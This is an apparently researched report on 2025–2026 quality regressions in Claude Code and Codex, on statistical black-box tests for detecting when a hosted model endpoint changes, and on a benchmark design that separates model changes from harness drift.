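4. The workaround had been hiding another fault, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the method returned completely wrong results.

Unlike ordinary rounding errors, this fault could discard the most probable token even when it was far ahead of the others. Whether it occurred depended on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic switched to an exact method, which may itself slightly change which borderline tokens can be sampled.

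Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, spot checks and releases to small groups. It says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, which missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For instance, if a coding agent writes a stray Thai word into a Python file, the next test run will probably crash and lead the agent to correct the file, so the trial takes more turns but still passes.

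Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations where users had run into the problems. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with the load-balancing change. It has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. This is probably its most useful remedy, because a test that always reaches the right server can't detect a routing error.

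### Three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces another wave of complaints to changes in Claude Code. These changes also affected Cowork (Anthropic's general-purpose agent) and the Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents). Anthropic says they did not affect the API.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. Claude Code sets the effort level and sends it with each request, so this was a change to the harness, not to how the models were served. In Anthropic's evaluations, medium effort had slightly reduced quality and made waits much shorter, and the company accepted that tradeoff. It restored the high default on April 7 after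 complaints.

A dialog in the product explained the change, so it was not strictly a silent update. Fortune (2026) described the change as quiet but also reported Anthropic's reply that the changelog had listed it. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, said the dialog gave users a chance to opt out. One user replied that they had noticed the new default only when output quality collapsed, and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Nobody reads the dialog in an automated evaluation, so the evaluation would have run at medium effort unless it set the level itself.

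On March 26, Anthropic made a change to delete the model's old reasoning from Claude Code sessions after an hour without activity, which was supposed to make it cheaper to return to them. Claude Code normally keeps this reasoning in the history so the model can see why it made each edit. The API also caches the history temporarily, which makes the next request faster and cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cache would be gone and the API would have to process the whole history again.

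Claude Code should have deleted earlier reasoning once each time a user returned to a session. Because of a bug, it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the current turn's reasoning was lost too. The agent could still see its edits and commands but not the reasons for them. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made later requests miss the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

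The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of automated tests and employees' own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions left idle. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning also hid it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on April 10.

On April 16, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with a system prompt that limited the model's final replies to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail, and included the instruction "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words". Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, which uses more tokens but, according to Anthropic, makes it smarter on hard problems. Text between tool calls stays in the history, and the model can use it as notes, so a strict limit probably left it with less of a plan to follow.

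Anthropic's internal testing had found no loss in quality over several weeks. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations and removed individual lines from the prompt to measure their effects. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20. Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation, give the number of runs or specify whether 3% means percentage points. With many evaluations, one may show a drop by chance, though a drop in both models makes that less likely.

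Anyone who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code before April 16 and Opus 4.7 in the next four days compared two system prompts as well as two models.

Each change reached different users at different times. Someone who always set high effort and never returned to an idle session would have noticed nothing until April 16. Someone who used the defaults and returned to sessions after long breaks would have had a worse agent from March 4, and one that was also worse at retaining earlier information from March 26. They would then have seen improvements on April 7 and 10, and another decline on April 16. The combined complaints from both kinds of user looked like one long decline with no clear beginning.

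### The audit of 6,852 sessions

Before Anthropic published its account, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chipmaker AMD, filed a detailed complaint on GitHub. TechRadar quotes her as saying that every senior engineer on her team had had similar experiences, but the analysis is based on one person's work. Ben Vanik (2026) published the full text in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* and explains that Claude wrote it from his own session logs. The analysis covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from January 30 to April 1, 2026.

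| Period | File reads per edit | Edits to files the model had not recently read |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

Anthropic's report supports Laurenzo's general complaint that Claude Code got worse in March, and it confirms that the default setting made the model reason less. It doesn't explain the steepest part of the decline, which came before any of the three changes. Reads per edit had already fallen to 3.2 in the last week of February.

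Vanik also estimated how much the model was thinking, even when the reasoning text was missing from the logs. Each block of reasoning carries a signature, and the signature's length correlates with the length of the reasoning at 0.97. The estimated median length fell from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 late that month. It was about 560 in the first five days of March and 600 after March 12, so the lower default on March 4 had little visible effect on the estimates.

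Cherny offered another explanation for February. Opus 4.6 had introduced adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, and Claude Code made it the default on February 9. The audit's baseline for reasoning ends on February 8, so the audit may be comparing an older model with Opus 4.6. If so, the change of model explains much of the apparent decline. Vanik's figures don't separate the models, so they can't be used to check this.

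In the complaint, Laurenzo also linked the decline to the disappearance of reasoning text from the logs between March 5 and 12. Cherny replied that this changed only what users could see, not the reasoning itself. Anthropic's report doesn't list it as a cause. The text began disappearing one day after the default effort changed, so the timing would match the decline even if hiding the text did no harm.

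The audit's suggestion that Anthropic rationed reasoning when its servers were busy has little support. After March 8, estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them, and the estimate for one of the best hours is based on only 13 blocks. In its 2025 report, Anthropic denied ever reducing quality because of demand, time of day or server load.

Vanik also changed how he worked. He ran one to three sessions at a time in February and five to ten or more in March, across ten projects. The percentages in the table imply only about 1,200 edits in the first period and 15,000 in the last, and the later work may have needed less reading per edit. The audit's most quoted figure, a rise from zero to about ten "stop-hook violations" a day, is even weaker evidence. The hook was a script that caught phrases such as "good stopping point" and made the agent continue. Vanik apparently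 wrote it after the trouble began, so the zero for earlier weeks is little evidence that the agent wasn't using such phrases then.

But Laurenzo may have been right about something the official report leaves out. In another comment, Cherny described five transcripts from a user whose requests all specified high effort. On the turns where the model had invented facts, such as the version of an API, it had done no reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off. Of two users who tried this, one reported a huge improvement and the other still got poor results. If Cherny was right, evaluators who used adaptive thinking through the API could have had the same problem, although Anthropic says the three changes in its report did not affect the API.

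### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. Users had reported worse results since around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on September 15. In *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo and the Codex Team, 2025), the developers concluded that no single large fault explained a lasting decline. They found several smaller problems:

- Evaluations showed slightly worse performance on some older hardware, which OpenAI removed from service.
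- More sessions were using compaction, and results got worse as the number of compactions in a session grew.
- The model sometimes deleted and recreated a file when it couldn't apply a patch, which could cause trouble if something interrupted it halfway.
- A bug in constrained sampling, which limits the tokens a model may choose so that its output has the required form, made some replies switch language in mid-sentence. It affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

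The team also evaluated every release of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards and two months of prompt changes, and found no regression. Release 0.45 performed equally well with about 10% fewer tokens. When the team compared the exact tokens that reached the model over several months, the only difference was two extra newlines around the tool descriptions, which it judged harmless.

These negative results are useful because they cover the harness and the serving separately. But OpenAI gives no scores or sample sizes, so readers can't tell how small a regression the tests would have detected. The team also removed more than 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) and planned to remove another 80. With so many flags, two users of the same release may well have been running different systems.

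OpenAI seems to have missed at least one fault in its search, although its tests included the affected release. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the developer johnzfitch traced a problem to a security step that ran before the main program in release 0.43, from October 1. The developer reported the cause, with benchmarks, on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day. This is the developer's own account, but it links to the public issue and the code change.

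Two later incidents are much less well documented. In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a user who expected GPT-5.3-Codex posted a log from February 12 with GPT-5.2 listed as the model in the reply. If the log is accurate, the affected requests went to a different model, and anyone who recorded the model name in each reply could have seen the change. Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex, acknowledged in May 2026 that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex for 48 hours.

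### Evidence from the company responsible

Providers can establish causes in ways that outsiders can't. Anthropic could look up which servers had handled a request, undo one change and see whether the fault disappeared. The day after the April report, Willison (2026) concluded from it that the harness, not the models, had caused the problems, but he had to rely on Anthropic's account.

Anthropic also has an interest in which explanation is accepted, since a harness mistake is less embarrassing than a deliberate cut in quality. InfoQ (2026) reports that users remained suspicious of the latency explanation, and that Anthropic told Fortune that computing capacity was constrained across the industry. Some users also objected that Anthropic's report did not address Claude Code handing subtasks to Haiku, a cheaper model.

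The April account is easier to check than the one from 2025. It includes dates, release numbers and the exact wording of the harmful instruction, so an outsider can add that instruction to a prompt and measure the effect. The 2025 account describes a routing error and a compiler fault on Anthropic's servers, which nobody outside the company can recreate.

None of these reports shows how often such faults occur. Anthropic's two investigations and OpenAI's all began with user complaints, so a fault that lowered scores by a point without causing odd symptoms might never have been investigated. At least one other fault occurred between Anthropic's two reports, and the April report doesn't mention it. According to a member of the Claude Code team, a problem in the harness began on January 26, 2026, and Anthropic undid the change two days later. Regular outside tests are better suited to measuring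 how often faults occur.

More changes to a product create more opportunities for faults. An article on the Japanese technology site @IT, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, summarises an October 2026 post by Anthropic about how it reviews changes to Claude Code. Between June and September, the number of changes merged into the product more than doubled, while the share later undone fell by over 40%. If the actual figures are close to those thresholds, the number of undone changes still rose by about a fifth. Most of the undone changes probably had nothing to do with the quality of the agent's code. A change to the system prompt or the cache, where two of the three faults in April arose, usually needs one person's approval after automated checks.

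### What an outside evaluator would have seen

Evaluators can test a pinned model through the API in their own harness, or test the hosted agent as users get it. The table shows which of the faults could have affected each approach.

| Fault | Own harness and the provider's API | Benchmark run in the hosted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests, 2025 | yes | yes |
| Corrupted output, 2025 | yes | yes |
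| Faulty token selection, 2025 | yes, mainly with Haiku 3.5 | if the agent used an affected model |
| Lower default effort, 2026 | no | yes, unless the evaluator set the effort |
| Deleted reasoning, 2026 | no | almost never |
| Verbosity instruction, 2026 | no | yes, for four days |
| Compaction in Codex, 2025 | no | only in long trials |

In early August 2025, misrouting was too rare to visibly change a benchmark score, so an evaluator could have encountered the fault without detecting it. By the end of the month, an evaluator using Anthropic's API might have seen a small drop, while one testing the same model through Bedrock would have seen almost none. Both channels used the same weights, so a difference between their scores would have pointed to a serving problem.

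An evaluator who ran a pinned API model in their own harness in March and April 2026 should have seen steady scores. They could have correctly concluded that the model hadn't changed, but would have been wrong to dismiss the complaints about Claude Code. Scores from a harness built on the Agent SDK could have shifted, because the changes that affected Claude Code also affected the SDK.

Testing Claude Code itself could have revealed the lower default effort, though Anthropic gives no figure for the loss in quality. The bug that deleted reasoning would have been much harder to find, because benchmark trials normally start in a new session and run without an hour's pause, so they would rarely have triggered it. A test would have to start a task, leave the session idle for more than an hour and then ask the agent to continue.

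The verbosity instruction was in use for only four days, so an evaluator who tested once a month had about a 13% chance of testing during that time. Even then, if the instruction lowered scores by 3 percentage points, comparing a 500-task run from before the change with one during it would have had only about an even chance of showing a significant drop.

Pinning the version of Claude Code would probably have kept the old system prompt and default effort in place. Without pinning, an evaluation that ran for several days could easily have spanned more than one version, since Anthropic's changelog dates version 2.1.113 to April 17 and 2.1.114 to April 18. According to @IT, however, Anthropic puts new behaviour behind feature flags and can switch it off without releasing a new version, so even a pinned version can behave differently from one day to the next.

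## Outside tests that detect a changed model

An evaluator can test the endpoint directly instead of waiting for a provider's report. With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read replies but can't see the weights, the serving software or the hardware, so they have to judge from the replies alone whether the endpoint still serves the same model as it did on an earlier date.

### The change-detection problem

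Let $P_0(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the endpoint answered prompt $x$ with text $y$ on the first date, and $P_1(y \mid x)$ the same probability on the second date. A test decides between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P_0(\cdot \mid x) = P_1(\cdot \mid x) \text{ for every } x, \qquad H_1: P_0(\cdot \mid x) \neq P_1(\cdot \mid x) \text{ for some } x.$$

A false alarm is a reported change when $H_0$ is true. A missed change is silence when $H_1$ is true. Their rates are

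$$\alpha = \Pr(\text{alarm} \mid H_0), \qquad \beta = \Pr(\text{no alarm} \mid H_1),$$

and $1-\beta$ is the power of the test. The query cost is the price of the tokens that the test uses, multiplied by how often the evaluator runs it.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines the null hypothesis, $H_0$, as the weights being equal. But replies depend on both the weights $M$ and the serving setup $V$, so an alarm means only that at least one of them has changed.

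Frequent testing can produce many false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 a year on an endpoint that never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) handles this with e-values, statistics whose expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed. The evaluator can multiply successive e-values and raise the alarm when the product reaches 20. An unchanged endpoint then has at most a 5% chance of triggering the alarm, however long the monitoring lasts.

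The evaluator also needs replies from the first date, which can't be collected later. For an open-weight model, replies from the published weights can serve as the reference instead, but this comparison tests whether the endpoint matches those weights, and an endpoint can differ from them without changing over time. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) separates substitution, where a provider serves a different model from the one it names, from drift within a single named model.

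### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on eight tasks. OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots, so the study compared known versions and didn't detect a silent update.

For the coding task, the researchers sent each model's reply directly to the online judge of LeetCode, a site with programming exercises. The judge accepted 52% of GPT-4's answers to 50 easy problems in March and only 10% in June. But the June version had put its code between Markdown markers, three backquotes before and after, which aren't valid Python. When the researchers removed all non-code text, GPT-4's score rose from 52% to 70%, and GPT-3.5's from 46% to 48%. The formatting therefore accounted for the whole of GPT-4's 42-point fall and hid an apparent gain of 18 points. (With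 50 problems, the gain itself is borderline, with a p-value of about 0.06 if the two sets of answers count as separate samples.)

The prompt had asked for the code only, so the June version did follow instructions less well. The update would have helped a program that removed Markdown but broken one that ran the reply unchanged. GPT-4 also improved from 1.2% to 37.8% on a task that used a question-answering agent built with the LangChain framework. Chen and colleagues note that the March version sometimes found the right answer but wrote it in a form that LangChain couldn't read.

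In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) criticised the first version of the paper. They distinguished a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt) and found no evidence that capability had declined. Their main objection to the coding result was that the researchers had not checked whether the code was correct once the extra text was removed. The revised paper includes that check, and the result supports the objection.

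Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the arithmetic task is weaker. The original test used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. They added 500 composite numbers and concluded that all the models were mostly guessing. Chen and colleagues then tested 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's score still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. To score 84%, the March version must have recognised at least 68% of the composites.

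Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups testing different composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. The March version could apparently recognize composites with a small factor but not those without one. The June version answered "composite" almost every time and no longer wrote out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it.

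Repeating a benchmark is also an expensive way to monitor an endpoint. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes DailyBench, which tested five models four times a day. It stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, and a coding agent's trials would cost far more. The tests below don't check whether answers are right, so they can use much shorter replies.

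### Comparing sampled text

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of replies to the same prompts. In their main experiments they used 25 prompts, each a random 100-character string from Wikipedia for the model to continue, and sampled an average of ten 50-token replies per prompt from each source. For two replies $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token (or character):

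$$k(y, y') = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}.$$

It then averages this count over pairs within the first collection ($\bar k_{00}$), within the second ($\bar k_{11}$) and across the two ($\bar k_{01}$). The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \bar k_{00} + \bar k_{11} - 2\bar k_{01}.$$

If replies from the same source agree at 12 positions on average and replies from different sources at 10, the statistic is $12 + 12 - 20 = 4$. To find out whether 4 is unusually large, the test shuffles the replies between the collections many times and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value of at least 4.

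The test needs only text from the API. Its median power was 77.4% against quantised models (with weights stored in fewer bits) and watermarked ones (with a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could also detect further training on programming data, even though the test prompts were unrelated to programming.

Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. For Llama-3.1 8B, the test flagged two providers with Wikipedia prompts and four with a set of programming problems, though the programming replies were also longer. Percy Liang, one of the authors, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose this and say they didn't share the work with the company before publication.

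Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025), in *You've Changed*, reduce each text to simple features, such as its word count or how positive it sounds. They ask a model for thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then compare the distribution of each feature with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

$$D_{\mathrm{KS}} = \max_z |F_0(z) - F_1(z)|,$$

where $F_0(z)$ and $F_1(z)$ are the shares of texts in each collection whose feature value is at most $z$. When they test many features, they lower the significance threshold to compensate. This method also needs only text, but a great deal of it.

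They also mixed text from two OpenAI models to imitate a provider that sends some requests to a different model. With 11,000 texts in each collection, comparing word counts detected a 3% difference in the mixture 97% of the time but never detected a 2% difference. This cutoff is suspiciously sharp, and the collections seem to have shared many of their texts, which would remove most of the random variation found in real monitoring. Small changes in the mixture are hard to detect anyway, because replacing 1% of the texts can change $D_{\mathrm{KS}}$ by at most 0.01, and even with 22,000 independent texts in each collection, only a value above about 0.013 is significant at the 5% level.

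Text comparisons also react to a system prompt that the provider adds to every request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool calls instead. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one the model picks. It repeats this 50 times in each of 20 situations. The statistic is the sum of squared differences between the two sets of tool-choice frequencies. The threshold again comes from shuffling.

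The tool-call test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised no alarm when it compared any of the 36 models with itself. When the researchers added system prompts to unchanged models, it raised false alarms in 7% of cases, compared with 67% for model equality testing and 53% for a rank-based test. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the rank-based test also needs token probabilities from a reference model.

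Whether those alarms are false depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A new system prompt can change a coding agent's score without changing the model's weights, so someone who monitors the whole service would want the alarm. Someone who suspects a swapped model would prefer the tool-call test. Small updates are harder for that test to detect, though, because two versions of one model are likely to choose tools more similarly than two different models do.

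### Tracking the log-probabilities of one token

Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest few probabilities, known as log-probabilities or logprobs. These logprobs contain much more information than the token, which is one random draw from the distribution.

The method in *Log Probability Tracking* sends the single letter "x", asks for one token of output, and records between 5 and 20 log-probabilities. The same request gives slightly different values each time because of rounding and batching on the server, so the test compares averages over many requests. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the test assigns it the lowest value on that list. With $\bar a_i^{(0)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ as the average log-probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $K$ as the number of tokens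 seen in either, the statistic is

$$L = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| \bar a_i^{(0)} - \bar a_i^{(1)} \right|.$$

For example, if one token's average moves from −0.50 to −0.58 and another's from −1.20 to −1.08, $L$ is 0.10. The p-value again comes from shuffling requests between the periods. A single arbitrary prompt is enough to detect most changes because further training or quantisation usually alters weights throughout the model.

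To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 58 altered versions of each of five small open-weight models, with changes ranging from a single step of further training to the removal of all the weights. They measured detection accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a changed model gives a larger test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to chance, and 1 is perfect.

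| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for the first two methods overlap a lot, so log-probabilities may be only slightly more accurate than the algebra questions, but their costs differ greatly. However, the $0.14 pays for one request an hour at GPT-4.1 prices. A test needs many requests, so evidence of a change takes about a day to build up.

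The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers every hour for over four months. For each endpoint, they compared the latest 24 requests with the previous 24. They reported a change only if $L$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

This rule is far less sensitive than the laboratory test. An $L$ of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. A single step of further training would rarely change them that much, yet the laboratory test could often detect one. The strict rule kept false alarms down, but it must have missed many smaller changes.

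It still found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes are spread evenly over time, an average endpoint in this group has about a one-in-five chance of a suspected change between March and June. Rates varied widely by provider. Fireworks had nine suspected changes in 4.1 years of combined monitoring, while OpenAI had none in 6.9 years. Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37, so publishing a model's weights does not guarantee that its endpoint will stay the same.

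No provider confirmed any of the 37 changes, so nobody outside the companies knows how many were new weights, new software or something else. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about the changes found by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

The method also depends on the provider's cooperation. It needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter returned. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter, which blocked the one-token probe there but not on OpenAI's own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the prompt "x" and return stored log-probabilities.

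### Prompts on the border between two tokens

The test that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues published in February 2026 needs neither log-probabilities nor long replies. It looks for prompts to which two first tokens are almost equally probable, which the researchers call border inputs. If a model's raw scores for two tokens differ by $d$, the first token's probability at temperature $\tau$, ignoring all other tokens, is

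$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/\tau}}.$$

Suppose the scores are tied and an update moves them apart by 0.01. At temperature 1, $p$ rises from 50% to 50.25%, a change that would take an enormous number of requests to detect. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. The researchers prove in general that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt becomes extremely sensitive to almost any small change, while a prompt with one clear winner becomes useless for detecting such changes.

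The test has four steps:

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature 0, and keep those that produce more than one answer. Rounding and batching on the server break the ties differently from one request to the next.
2. Choose five of these prompts and send each one 50 times to record the reference frequencies.
3. On each later date, send each prompt three more times.
4. Compare the frequencies.

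The simplest comparison raises the alarm if a token appears in one set of replies and not in the other. With only three new replies, this would often misfire, because an unchanged endpoint with a 50:50 tie gives the same answer three times in a row a quarter of the time. To measure accuracy at different alarm thresholds, the researchers needed a graded measure instead of a yes-or-no answer, so they used the total variation distance, averaged over the five prompts:

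$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2} \sum_y |\hat P_0(y) - \hat P_1(y)|.$$

If the reference replies to a prompt were split 26 to 24 and the three new ones all match the more common answer, the distance for that prompt is 0.48. All five prompts would each get three matching replies by chance only about one time in a thousand.

The test detected altered versions of nine open-weight models with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly monitoring. Model equality testing reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. The researchers found at least one border input on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, but they sampled only cheap endpoints, which leaves out the most expensive coding models.

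Hidden reasoning can also block a probe that relies on the first token. On Amazon Bedrock, two gpt-oss models wrote reasoning that the API didn't return, so the first token wasn't visible. Switching reasoning off reveals it on some endpoints, but the probe then tests a mode that a coding agent may not use.

In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found changes on eight. One matched a public notice that Together AI was redirecting an old Mistral model's name to a newer, larger model. The provider's own record confirms that change, which makes it better evidence than the earlier monitoring produced. But the alarm rule required a shift to last at least four days, so the test would have missed a fault like the corrupted output that affected Anthropic's Opus models for three days in August 2025.

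### Detected changes and coding scores

A statistically certain change may have no effect on a coding benchmark. If a provider installs a new compiler that changes the order in which numbers are added, the average log-probabilities may shift by a tiny but consistent amount, which a test will detect with enough requests. Individual coding trials may also take different paths, but the agent's chance of solving each task could stay the same. In one case in the log-probability study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. The researchers attributed this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

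Gao and colleagues compared a statistic for how much two endpoints' replies differ with the gap in their scores on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The correlation was moderate, with the statistic accounting for about 39% of the variation in the score gaps ($R^2 = 0.392$). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different replies but had similar scores, often because both solved less than 10% of the problems. For instance, one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense. Each HumanEval problem asks for a single function, so the correlation could be even weaker for long agentic tasks.

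The laboratory tests can often detect a single step of further training, whereas rerunning about 450 SWE-bench tasks can reliably detect only score shifts of several points or more. Most alarms from such a sensitive test will therefore come from changes too small to confirm or rule out with a coding benchmark.

A harmful change can also leave the probe's result the same. Chauvin and colleagues give the example of a provider that shortens replies at busy times by making the model more likely to stop, which needn't affect the first token. Lowering the reasoning effort may well shift the first token's probabilities if the provider passes the effort level to the model as part of the prompt, but it won't if the provider just cuts the reasoning off earlier.

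Faults that affect only some requests are hard to detect because the statistic averages over all requests. At the peak of Anthropic's routing error, 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 went to the wrong servers. If 16% of a probe's requests had gone there, the average log-probabilities would have moved by only 16% of the difference in log-probabilities between the wrong servers and the right ones. That difference would have had to exceed 6.25 to pass the threshold of 1.0, so the probabilities would have had to differ by a factor of more than 500.

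The prompt "x" is only one or two tokens long, so the reply to it would not reveal a fault in how the server stores or processes long inputs. Such a fault could affect coding agents, whose history can fill a large part of the context window. An evaluator could replay the history of a recorded coding trial and compare only the next reply, which would test the model on the kind of input the agent sends. But at the prices in the log-probability study, a history of 100,000 tokens costs $0.30 per request, or about $2,600 a year for one request an hour.

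## Designing a monitor that separates model change from harness drift

An endpoint probe can show that a hosted model has changed, but not whether it now writes worse code. A coding benchmark measures how well the model codes, but its score also depends on the harness. An evaluator can separate model changes from harness changes fairly well by running two series of trials on the same tasks.

The frozen series keeps the harness, container images, tasks and grader fixed and sends requests to the hosted model. Only the weights $M$ and the serving $V$ can change, so this series shows whether the served model has changed. The as-shipped series runs the newest release of the provider's agent with default settings to show what users get. Neither series distinguishes new weights from new serving.

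### Keeping the frozen series frozen

An open-source harness suits the frozen series best, because a provider can use feature flags to change its own agent even when the release is pinned. But fixing the version number isn't enough. Liu and Han found that OpenCode's search tools download a program the first time they run. None of their three harnesses sent sampling settings, so the provider set the temperature. The evaluator should install such programs in advance, set the reasoning effort and sampling explicitly, and keep memory and time limits the same.

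The grader needs its own check. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) addresses a similar problem, in which a language model judges another system's output and may itself change without notice. Li's monitor regularly has the current judge grade a fixed set of answers that humans have already graded. Changes to the system can't affect those answers, so if the judge's grades for them shift, the judge has changed. When Li replaced one Gemini judge with another, the monitor identified the judge as the cause in all 60 runs.

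A coding monitor can do the same with old patches. The evaluator could store 100, half of which passed, and regrade them every week. This needs no model calls, and a changed verdict points to a change in the grader or the container. Some tests fail at random, so the evaluator should first grade each patch several times and drop any with mixed results.

### Reading the two series together

| Frozen series | As-shipped series | Most likely explanation |
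|---|---|---|
| steady | steady | no change large enough to detect |
| steady | falls | a harness release, a new default or a feature flag |
| falls | falls about as much | a change in the served model, or a fault in the evaluator's own machines or containers |
| falls | steady | a harness release that makes up for the model's loss, or a model change that hurts only in the frozen harness |
| rises | rises | a better model, or one that has seen the tasks in training |

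Claude Code's April 2026 verbosity instruction would have produced the second pattern, and the August 2025 serving faults would have produced the third, if either series had been large enough to show them.

The fourth pattern is the hardest to interpret. A new model may do worse in an old harness because it has learned the conventions of the provider's newest one. The frozen series would then fall even though users had lost nothing.

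A frozen series in a single harness can also miss a model change, as would have happened in mini-SWE-agent when DeepSeek replaced V4-Flash with V4.1-Flash. Adding more tasks won't fix this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that lasting differences between models account for less of the variation in scores than the harness, benchmark and individual tasks combined. Splitting the frozen trials between a minimal harness and a full one may therefore be worthwhile.

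### Old and new model in old and new harness

Providers often release a new model and a new harness version together, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and its new system prompt. The as-shipped series then shows only the combined effect. To separate them, the evaluator runs both models in both harness versions during the same few days. The scores here are invented:

| | Old harness | New harness | Harness effect |
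|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 58% | 56% | −2 |
| New model | 61% | 66% | +5 |
| Model effect | +3 | +10 | |

Write $S_{ij}$ for the score of model $i$ in harness $j$, with 0 for old and 1 for new. The average model effect, the average harness effect and the interaction are

$$A_M = \tfrac12\big[(S_{10}-S_{00}) + (S_{11}-S_{01})\big] = 6.5,$$

$$A_H = \tfrac12\big[(S_{01}-S_{00}) + (S_{11}-S_{10})\big] = 1.5,$$

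$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00} = 7.$$

The two averages add up to the 8 points that users gain. The interaction, which is the model's effect in the new harness minus its effect in the old one, is 7 points. That is larger than either harness effect, so "the new model is 6.5 points better" poorly describes the model's gain in either harness.

An interaction takes more data to detect than an average effect. With 500 tasks, one run per cell and a flip rate of 12%, each score has a standard deviation of 1.1 points. The standard error is also 1.1 points for the average model effect, but 2.2 points for the interaction. The evaluator could detect an average effect of about 3 points with 80% probability, but only an interaction of 6 points or more. Detecting a 3-point interaction with the same probability would take four times as many trials.

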